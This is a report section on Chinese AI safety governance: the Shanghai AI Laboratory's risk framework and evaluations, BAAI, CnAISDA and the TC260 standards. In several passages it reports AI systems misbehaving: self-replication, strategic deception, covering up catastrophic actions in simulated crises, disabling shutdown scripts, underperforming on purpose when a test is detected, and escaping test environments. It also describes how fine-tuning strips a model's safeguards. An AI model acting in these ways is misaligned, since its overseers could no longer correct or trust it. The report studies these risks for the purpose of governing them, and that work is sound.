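The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the risk framework in July 2026. Four months later, Concordia AI and Zhipu published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). According to the companion, the red lines in version 2.0 cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control now seems to include several of the older areas, including self-replication.

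In the framework, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safeguards. The developer considers three things to judge where a model stands relative to these lines. The *deployment environment* is where and how people will use the model, including who can supervise it. The *threat source* is who or what could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or the model itself. The *enabling capability* is any ability of the model that would make the harm possible. The companion adds a fourth, society's resilience, or how well people can withstand and recover from the harm.

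The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. The table gives the usual action for each zone and the companion's version for open-weight models.

| Zone | Usual action | Action for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard safety measures | Release the weights, provided that the risk from modified versions is also acceptable |
| Yellow | Deploy only with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer the model online while deciding about the weights |
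| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

Cyber offence shows how the steps fit together. The laboratory distinguishes the danger of a model helping a human attacker from that of a model carrying out an attack by itself. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into simulated company networks without help, but usually fails when someone is defending them. The model refuses to attack real targets, and the developer wants to release its weights.

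The refusals count for little, because the companion requires the developer to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after retraining. The developer should therefore remove the model's safeguards and run the tests again. The modified model might break into more networks but still fail to get past a competent defender.

Tse and colleagues then describe four kinds of possible attackers, from ordinary users who copy jailbreaks off the internet to groups with as much money and skill as a developer. These attackers can help each other. If a professional team strips out a model's safeguards and posts the result online, an ordinary criminal only has to download it. The deployment environment adds to the risk when people can download the weights, because the developer can't see what they do with them or cut anyone off.

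Defenders can also use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If they can do so fast enough, the developer could reasonably choose the yellow zone. The developer would then let security firms try the model first, offer it to the public online next, and publish the weights only if the results were reassuring. If the stripped model could defeat well-defended networks and cause the kind of damage described in the red line, the developer should suspend the release. It has to decide this before publishing the weights, because afterwards it can only help others limit the damage.

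The sequence is sensible, but it does not settle borderline cases. The companion recommends a "holistic judgment" of all the considerations, with no separate test or pass mark for each, so two competent teams could put the same model in different zones. A company that wants to release its model will be tempted to view defenders more generously.

The resilience test is especially hard to apply to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues say the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society receiving it, but an open-weight model reaches every country at once. Hospitals in Shanghai may be able to patch their computers within days while hospitals elsewhere take months. Developers would have to hold back many more models to meet a threshold based on the least prepared country, but one based on the best prepared would leave the others at risk.

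### What the evaluations found

The laboratory published its first test results alongside version 1.0. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none of the 18 models evaluated crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research either. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, crossed it.

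The laboratory's self-replication result is surprisingly mild compared with that of Fudan's larger study four months earlier, in which 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. The two teams used different models and tests, which may explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from their different definitions of a red line, and neither team's headline result means much without its definition. Fudan counted a successful copy as crossing the line. The laboratory's framework also considers the environment and the source of the threat, so it can put a model in the green zone even if the model copied itself on an unguarded test machine. The laboratory's approach is better for deciding what to do about a particular model, while Fudan's gives an earlier warning.

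A second edition followed in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 models, eight of them from six Chinese companies: two each from Alibaba and ByteDance, and one each from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DeepSeek is not in the list of models, although the text mentions it as one of the families covered, perhaps a leftover from the previous edition. The list also contains none of the laboratory's own models. Because the laboratory competes with the companies it tests, its evaluations would be more convincing if it published its own models' results next to theirs.

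The researchers tested cyber offence with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an agent has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. The models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or difficult analysis of unfamiliar software. They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at learning from errors. The researchers also expanded a more realistic test of autonomous attacks to 32 simulated environments. Later models may not have the same weaknesses, since developers are working to make agents better at correcting their mistakes.

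The persuasion tests measured how far one model could change another's opinions. Newer reasoning models were much better at this than the previous generation. Liu and colleagues also trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62.36 per cent without making them less capable. A model's stated opinion may be easier or harder to change than a person's.

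The most useful finding for companies is that models became dishonest in unrelated areas as well when the researchers fine-tuned them on data in which only 1 to 5 per cent of the examples were misaligned. A busy team could miss so few bad examples. The result fits with Ji and colleagues' finding at Peking University that a small amount of bad data can undo safety training. Reducing the share of bad examples made the models only slightly more honest. A company that fine-tunes on its users' conversations therefore has a good reason to check the data first, even though partial cleaning may not help much.

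For uncontrolled AI research, the researchers tested agents that change as they work by storing memories and building tools for later use. Such an agent can learn an unsafe shortcut in one task and repeat it in the next. Telling the agents to be careful gave only superficial protection. The researchers also followed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that interacting with other agents may not make them less safe. They also added a self-replication scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination.

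The 2026 edition did not repeat the first edition's biological, chemical and collusion tests on the new models, although these cover some of the most serious risks. The laboratory has therefore published no findings on whether models that appear only in the 2026 edition could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The 2026 summary also omits the first edition's overall statement about zones, which makes it harder to tell whether the field as a whole has moved closer to the red lines.

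### SafeWork-R1

The laboratory has also tried to build a safer model. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that handles images as well as text. Its training method, SafeLadder, begins after pre-training and proceeds in stages, using large-scale reinforcement learning with safety as a goal. The model answers prompts, several "verifiers" judge the answers by different principles, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safe RLHF, the Peking University method, also used separate judges for separate goals, but its judges were trained on human rankings of answers.

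The laboratory then added three techniques that work while the model is running. The model can search for and reconsider an answer before giving it. A second model can estimate how good possible answers are and steer the first towards better ones. The user can also edit the model's written reasoning to correct it.

The paper reports that SafeWork-R1 improved in both safety and general reasoning, and takes this as evidence that the two can rise together. The result is worthwhile because many developers worry that safety training makes a model less useful. But the laboratory was assessing its own model, in support of its own director's principle. Concordia AI, which is usually sympathetic to the laboratory, reports the model's "intrinsic safety reasoning" as the authors' claim. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the method achieves the 45-degree law, but without a common scale for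 safety and capability, the results can show at most that both improved.

A good independent check would include trying to undo the training by fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues point out often defeats current safeguards. The verifiers may have produced more durable safeguards, but good scores on ordinary safety tests would not show this. Anyone who has the weights can bypass the three running-time techniques by leaving them out.

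SafeWork-R1 is probably most useful as a demonstration of SafeLadder. SafeLadder works on a pre-trained model, so a company could try it without starting from scratch. The laboratory has also built SafeWork-T1, a platform for training safe reasoning models, and SafeWork-V1, which checks AI-written code by mathematical proof.

### What happens when a company ignores it

Concordia AI calls the framework a "guideline" for developers, and it does not oblige companies or the government to respond to the laboratory's findings. If the laboratory concludes that an Alibaba model is in the yellow zone, it can publish the finding. Alibaba can strengthen its safeguards, dispute the result or do nothing, and the government could act on the finding.

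The timing of the laboratory's tests also limits its influence. It finished testing for the 2026 edition on 31 January. Judging by their version numbers, one of the Alibaba models dated from the previous July and the Moonshot model from September, so people had been using them for months. Seven of the 13 models were open-weight, so anyone could examine them without the developer's permission, but a developer cannot recall such a model if the results are bad. To prevent harm, the laboratory would need access before release, which only the developer can grant.

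Evidence that developers use the framework is hard to find. Zhou's publication list at Tsinghua includes the 2025 evaluation report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), with a note that international AI safety institutions have adopted it. The note does not name the institutions or mention any company, and "adopted" could mean anything from using the zones in official decisions to borrowing a test.

Three Zhipu employees wrote the framework's companion for open-weight models with five people from Concordia AI. The companion, which keeps the red and yellow lines from version 2.0, cites Zhipu's August 2026 release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Zhipu, citing the danger of misuse, first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

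This is the kind of behaviour that the yellow zone calls for, and it presumably slowed Zhipu down somewhat in a very competitive market. But it does not establish that the framework caused the decision. The release came after version 2.0 but about three months before the companion, which does not state which zone GLM-5.3 was in. Zhipu may have reached the same policy independently and then helped to write it down. The companion is also mostly a set of recommendations for developers, and it does not commit Zhipu to following them for its next model.

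Zhipu's help with writing the rules has advantages, because the company knows which measures are practical and its staff are more likely to follow advice they helped to write. Zhipu also has an interest in the result. The companion recommends only light measures for models well below the level of the best closed ones, on the grounds that such models add little to what an attacker can already get. That argument is reasonable, but it also suits any developer that trails its American competitors. However, the companion sets stricter thresholds for open weights than for closed models of the same ability, and it warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

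The companion's treatment of loss of control is less convincing. It adopts the red lines for loss of control but leaves it out of the list of risks that open release makes worse, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release does so. The self-replication tests are at least some evidence, since an agent needs its own weights to copy itself completely and open release makes them available. This may matter little if companies secure their servers so poorly that a closed model could steal its weights, but the companion should still discuss it.

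The companion's most promising safeguard is filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. Recent studies that it cites found that models trained this way resist malicious retraining much better. This supports the Fudan group's proposal to remove material about AI agents, although a user can still give a model the missing information in a prompt. The laboratory could test filtering on models that it trains itself, but neither it nor a university can apply the method to a company's model after release. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have to filter the data for Qwen, Kimi and GLM themselves, before an outside evaluator has a model to test.

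## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other Beijing institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is nearly two years older than the Shanghai AI Laboratory and has a similar position in Beijing. But it has published much less safety research, and matters more for the meetings it holds and the researchers it funds. Other state-backed institutes in Beijing do overlapping work, often under the same professors. In 2025, BAAI and seven other institutions, two of them in Shanghai, formed CnAISDA to represent China abroad.

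### How Beijing set up BAAI

Beijing's science and technology commission launched BAAI in November 2018 together with Haidian, the district where Peking University and Tsinghua have their campuses. The Ministry of Science and Technology supported the project, and its minister and the mayor attended the opening, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists both universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among BAAI's backers, along with five companies, including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

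One of BAAI's main early programmes paid researchers at other institutions. It planned to give 300 scholars about $71,000 a year each (ChinAI, *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, 2019), or about $21 million a year in total. By January 2020 BAAI had accepted 65 scholars, only four of whom worked in the private sector. They could study anything except the topics on an unpublished list. Such flexible funding suits safety research, but safety was not one of BAAI's four research priorities at the time.

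The Beijing Municipal Government credits BAAI with assisting in more than 1,470 papers on all AI topics in its first three years. "Assisting" may sometimes mean little more than providing funding. In 2019, Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, gave the example of a paper on the world's largest dataset for detecting objects in images. BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, had claimed credit for the dataset, but the paper's supervising author was the chief scientist of Megvii, an AI company. The paper acknowledged support from BAAI and two established state funding schemes. Ding's "cynical take" was that BAAI mainly let bureaucrats believe they were doing "cool AI things", though he exempted its work on ethics and safety.

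His doubts look too harsh in hindsight. In 2021 BAAI released Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Logogram counts BAAI among the first Chinese organisations to develop large language models. Wu Dao's size doesn't make it better than GPT-3, but BAAI was clearly doing more than handing out grants. Companies have since taken the lead, including Zhipu, whose co-founder Tang Jie once ran BAAI's centre for open data.

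### Convening, testing and original research

BAAI's early safety work was mostly about principles. In May 2019 its centre for AI ethics and safety, led by Zeng Yi, published the Beijing AI Principles. According to DigiChina, they were among the first guidelines from a Chinese government-backed organisation to deal with privacy, freedom and rights in the use of AI. Such principles can influence later rules, but experts can agree on them without learning anything new about how models behave.

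BAAI's annual conference has probably had more influence. About 1,500 people attended the first one in 2019. The June 2024 conference included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and foreign speakers. Several Chinese panellists, responding to comments by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark, were enthusiastic about creating a Chinese AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats this as the first sign that China might create one. BAAI deserves credit for the panel, but some Chinese experts had been interested in the idea since November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their own institutes.

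Singer and colleagues name BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations. Together, the three test for problems ranging from answers that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singapore's interest is a modest sign that BAAI's testers are competent.

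Original safety research is BAAI's weakest area. Huang and six other researchers wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. It traces the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds that these categories roughly match Western ones but that the argument is often confused. In one passage, "consciousness" seems to mean the ability to learn efficiently, which the paper treats as desirable in an AI, but elsewhere it is what allows the AI to escape control. The paper also calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" to giving an AI human values, but says a paragraph later that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult.

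Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has since said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear, and has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development. Logogram points out that BAAI does not seem to follow this advice in its spending, since it has not been a major producer of safety research. Part of its contribution may be hard to see, because a Peking University professor with a BAAI grant will normally publish under the university's name. But Zhou Bowen has made much the same complaint about spending, and his laboratory in Shanghai supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China.

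### Zeng Yi's institutes

Zeng Yi, who led BAAI's ethics and safety centre, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He is one of the Chinese voices on AI risk best known abroad. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction and contributed to the International AI Safety Report that Yoshua Bengio led.

Beijing has had its own safety institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), since September 2024. Zeng is its director. Singer and colleagues compare it to a national safety institute at the municipal level and say it appears to carry out safety-related evaluations of Chinese models.

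Researchers from the academy have also worked on scaling human oversight to more capable AI systems. In a March 2025 paper with the social media company Xiaohongshu, they proposed a chain of criticism. One critic assesses the system's answer, a second assesses the first critic's assessment, and a person judges only the last step. In their experiments, people often found a critique of a critique easier to judge than the original answer, and judged it more accurately. Current models were poor at criticising their own work this way, so people could not simply hand the job over to them. Concordia AI credits the paper to the academy as a whole, so the researchers may have come from another of its many institutes.

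### The eight members of CnAISDA

By the autumn of 2024, several groups seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute. Shanghai set up a safety body in July, and Beijing followed with Zeng's institute in September. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute also appeared. In a speech at the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute.

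That is also the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. But DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that when CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025, its website listed neither Beijing-AISI nor the similar body in Shanghai among its members. The table gives the eight members it did list.

| Member | Type | Main connection with AI safety |
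|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Provides CnAISDA's address and several of its experts |
| Peking University | University | Home of Yaodong Yang's alignment group |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Employs Zeng Yi |
| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Holds conferences and tests models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Evaluates models for frontier risks |
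| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Does research with Tsinghua; led by Andrew Yao |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and works with companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Little previous work on AI safety |

The eight members are less independent of each other than they appear. Yao is also a dean at Tsinghua, Huang has posts at Peking University and BAAI, and CAICT and CCID answer to the same ministry. Beijing-AISI's absence may not mean much, because CnAISDA's website lists Zeng among its experts as a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Leaving out both cities' new institutes may have been the easiest way to avoid choosing between them.

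CCID, the most surprising member, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and part of it does testing for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it might provide administrative support or represent the interests of AI development alongside members more focused on safety.

Some members do serious research together. For *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models, in which an AI agent had to make decisions during a war, a pandemic or a similar crisis. Concordia AI reports that many models chose catastrophic actions without malicious instructions and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. The scenarios were artificial, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of how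 often they would do it in practice.

However, CnAISDA's members do this work. In mid-2025 CnAISDA itself appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

### A future national institute or a diplomatic front

On one reading, CnAISDA could grow into a national safety institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed government backing for CnAISDA. (The article and the Carnegie paper have the same authors, so they are not independent assessments.) CnAISDA also gives a platform to people with access to the leadership, such as Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Its founding document calls for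 early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Its members already know how to test models, so the government could give it a testing role without starting from scratch.

The other reading is that CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic front. Its website describes its job as representing China in dialogue with similar institutions abroad, and for the first months the site was only in English. China also had a clear diplomatic reason to create it. China was not among the ten members that launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, partly because it had no institute to send. A body made up of existing institutions solved that problem quickly and cheaply, without imposing new obligations on Chinese companies.

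CnAISDA's activities after the launch support the view that it serves a diplomatic purpose. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, it held panels with foreign experts on topics including how to verify compliance with international agreements and the risks from large numbers of AI agents. It also reissued voluntary company commitments, this time without DeepSeek's signature. The panels may have been useful, since many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time, but another country's AI safety institute would have spent much of its time testing models.

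China's testing of frontier risks expanded in 2026, but through individual members of CnAISDA. In February, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its second set of evaluations and CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark. These would have been obvious projects to give CnAISDA if the government had wanted it to become a national testing institute, so the diplomatic reading fits the evidence better so far. If CnAISDA received a budget for testing or the right to examine models before release, that would be strong evidence for the more ambitious reading.

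CnAISDA can help safety even as a diplomatic front. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to contact, and the scientists who represent China abroad can bring back ideas and use their new status to promote them at home. Singer and colleagues think many of its experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, even if the government backed the organisation mostly to gain a say in international discussions.

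### BAAI on the American Entity List

Six weeks after CnAISDA's launch, the United States restricted trade with BAAI, one of its members. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, announced in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that BAAI would be listed with effect from 25 March. The bureau said that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. In the notice, the bureau didn't specify which of the two did what, or describe the models or chips, but it listed addresses for both on the same floor of the same building.

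Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI any item covered by American export controls, including some made outside the United States, and the bureau will refuse applications by default. This could make BAAI's testing harder if it needs new chips to run the largest models.

BAAI called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and said the decision to add it to the US Entity List had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. "Private" is an odd description of an institute that a city commission and a district government launched, though it may be accurate about its legal form. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reported that BAAI also cited its participation in international dialogues on AI safety in its defense.

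The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, so an American researcher can still discuss safety with someone from BAAI. But the limits are unclear for technical subjects, and a cautious university lawyer may well advise against a joint project. AI Frontiers says the listing is sure to have a chilling effect, and The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted it would make international work on AI risks harder. Both predictions are plausible, but a cancelled project or a withdrawn invitation would be better evidence.

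A dispute in 2026 over NeurIPS, the conference where the Peking University group published BeaverTails, had a more concrete effect. The organisers issued a rule on American sanctions that seemed to exclude many Chinese institutions. They reversed it four days later and apologised, blaming poor communication with their lawyers. CAST, an influential Chinese science association, still refuses to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when it assesses scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). This gives Chinese safety researchers who want credit at home a reason to publish elsewhere. The dispute is unrelated to BAAI's listing and affects every field of AI.

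An American government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). This restraint may not have lasted. China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies on 21 October 2026, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

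### Why China has so many overlapping institutes

Competition between cities explains part of the overlap. The central government's 2017 AI plan set broad goals and left local governments to decide how to meet them. In 2018 Beijing launched BAAI, and Guangdong province opened the Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Shenzhen funds and manages. Shanghai unveiled its own laboratory in 2020. If local leaders are judged partly on innovation output, as Graylin reports, a mayor gains little from an excellent laboratory in another city. The two municipal safety institutes set up in 2024 fit this pattern.

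Ministries sponsor their own institutions. The science ministry supported BAAI, while the industry ministry has CAICT and CCID. Singer and colleagues suggest that the planning agency may have been CnAISDA's main sponsor, although CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is uncertain. A ministry that wants a say in AI policy benefits from having its own experts and would be reluctant to rely on another ministry's.

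Neither explanation accounts for the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry, which had both backed BAAI two years before. It also works with Peking University and Tsinghua. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had worked at the University of California. Offering a prominent scientist his own institute was probably a good way to attract him, since he might not have wanted to work under someone else at BAAI. The same habit of building institutes around well-known people may partly explain Beijing-AISI.

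Several institutes testing the same model could find more of its faults than one would, and conflicting results can show that the institutes define terms differently, as with self-replication at Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But experienced testers are scarce, and many small teams may each build a basic test when one larger team could have built a good one. A developer can also cite whichever result suits it, and none of these institutes can overrule the others.

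## How CAICT, TC260 and the industry alliance set company obligations

The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, while the institutes in Beijing and Shanghai can advise against releasing a model. A company has to file the service with the regulator and assess its safety before opening it to the public. The standards committee TC260 wrote the tests for that assessment. These tests are the most concrete safety obligation a Chinese developer has, and they deal much more with a chatbot's output than with the model's capabilities.

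### From training data to public launch

A company building a general chatbot in China has to prepare for the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 developed the standard from a technical document it had issued in February 2024. The standard took effect in November 2025.

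The first checks concern the training data. Before collecting text from a website, the company examines a sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the site. It samples again after collection and then filters everything. To check the filtering, an assessor reads at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. A second check uses keywords or a classifier on at least a tenth of the data. The threshold for this check is higher, at 98 per cent, presumably because software misses things a reader would notice.

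During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. It must also check the model regularly for backdoors.

Next, the company tests the chatbot's answers. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk and updates it every month. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This applies to the model's output before any filtering, so the company can't pass by attaching a keyword blocker to a model with no safety training. The requirement gives developers a reason to use alignment methods even if they care only about getting the chatbot approved.

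The 90 per cent threshold applies to the sample as a whole. If the company used all 2,000 questions, the chatbot could give 200 bad answers and still pass. Some types of risk need only 20 questions, so a chatbot that failed every question about one of them would lose only one percentage point.

Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals, one with questions the chatbot should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The sizes of all these banks come from an appendix that is formally for reference, while the 90 per cent threshold is a requirement in the main text.

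The company then submits its file to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews it before the national office does. TC260 also intended the standard as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so officials can ask the chatbot the same kinds of questions themselves. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China's national radio, Li Yangchun of a state cyberspace institute describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and official spot checks.

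In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, who works at the regulator's data and technology centre, says China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The standard already requires companies to deal with the first two, so some of its technical requirements are probably checked much less than the chatbot's answers are.

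Once the service launches, the company needs staff to monitor it and must reassess its safety after important updates. The company also has to monitor what users type and tell them that repeatedly entering illegal content can lead to suspension.

### How much of the test is political

The standard sorts the 31 types of risk into five groups. The table shows the minimum number of questions for each group, which is the number of risks in the group multiplied by the minimum number of questions for each risk.

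| Group | Risks | Questions per risk | Minimum questions | Share of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 | 9% |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 | 12% |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% |

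Three of the risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism or social instability. They account for 150 of the 1,130 required questions, or 13 per cent. The other five include terrorism and pornography, which many governments restrict, and "false and harmful information", which a censor could interpret broadly. A reasonable estimate of the political share is therefore 13 to 35 per cent. But the company chooses the subjects of the other 870 questions in the bank, so the share in a real test could be higher.

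A company's keyword library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each type of discrimination, so the first group makes up 64 per cent of these minimums. A draft companion standard on training data defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank.

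The bank of questions the company's chatbot should answer has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the company can't train it to refuse every question about China. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than refusing. The rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reports that the model would not evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject. The model answered a question about Donald Trump directly and in detail.

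None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could still count some dangerous answers as violations, for example by classing bomb-making instructions as promoting terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws". But an agent that copies itself to another server or hides its abilities from a tester hasn't necessarily written anything illegal. A model could do very well on these questions and still fail the self-replication tests at Fudan or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

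Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the standard's main drafters, acknowledges this limit. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, she says China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Companies seem to have set their priorities accordingly. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds that people in the Chinese industry still focus mainly on immediate matters such as chip restrictions, filing and content compliance. A safety team whose main task is getting the next chatbot through filing will naturally spend its time on the 31 risks.

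### What binds a company

Chinese AI policy documents often look alike, with the same agencies and much the same vocabulary, but they differ greatly in force.

| Type of document | Example | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | The filing and safety assessment for public chatbots | The regulator can block the service |
| Recommended standard | GB/T 45654-2025 | No automatic penalty, but its filing may fail |
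| Guidance | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | Nothing directly |
| Voluntary pledge | The industry alliance's safety commitments | Possible damage to its reputation |

The "T" in GB/T means that a standard is recommended. A catalogue entry for GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), gives it that status. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing process, which is compulsory. A company could in theory prove its chatbot's safety in some other way, but few would want to try this with a product ready to launch. In its note on the translation, however, CSET doubts that the stricter provisions, such as keeping personal information out of the training data, are enforceable in an industry with fierce competition and constant new releases.

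The standard also leaves out some of the activities that matter most for frontier risk. It covers services that a company offers to the public, for example through a chat window or a programming interface. Publishing a model's weights for download may not count as such a service, and using a model only inside the company clearly does not. If our Hangzhou company trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own researchers, it would have no reason under the standard to test the model.

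According to Concordia AI, the AI clause that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 creates no new binding obligations for developers and is mainly a policy signal. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide to classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but it is only guidance.

### What version 3.0 of the framework changed

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework belongs in the third row of the table. Its latest version came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the regulator's guidance, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on 新华网, the state news agency Xinhua's website. The day after its release, a foreign ministry spokesman described its contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'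 Warnings* (2026).

Recommendations from this source still deserve a company's attention. The Carnegie Endowment said version 2.0 was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

The biggest change in version 3.0 is that it gives AI agents and robots their own categories of risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the versions, drawing on an explanation by Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Version 1.0 dealt with flaws in AI systems and risks in their use, and version 2.0 added wider effects on society, such as those on employment.

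It also has an appendix on managing agents. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A human approves its riskiest actions, and when the agent is taken out of service, someone withdraws its login details and shuts down anything it has left running. Other additions include conditions for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision. OhmyNews also lists five levels of risk among the additions, but SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the previous version introduced the principles for grading risks.

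The new passages on model behaviour are the closest to the research in this report. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may not be able to predict or control how fast this happens.

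The internet regulator supervised the framework, which lists deception and resistance to shutdown as risks, so officials can no longer easily dismiss these as foreign concerns. But the framework also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A company could therefore support the framework because it wants more Chinese chips. For now, the standard under which developers file chatbots has no question about whether a model deceives its testers.

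### Who writes the standards

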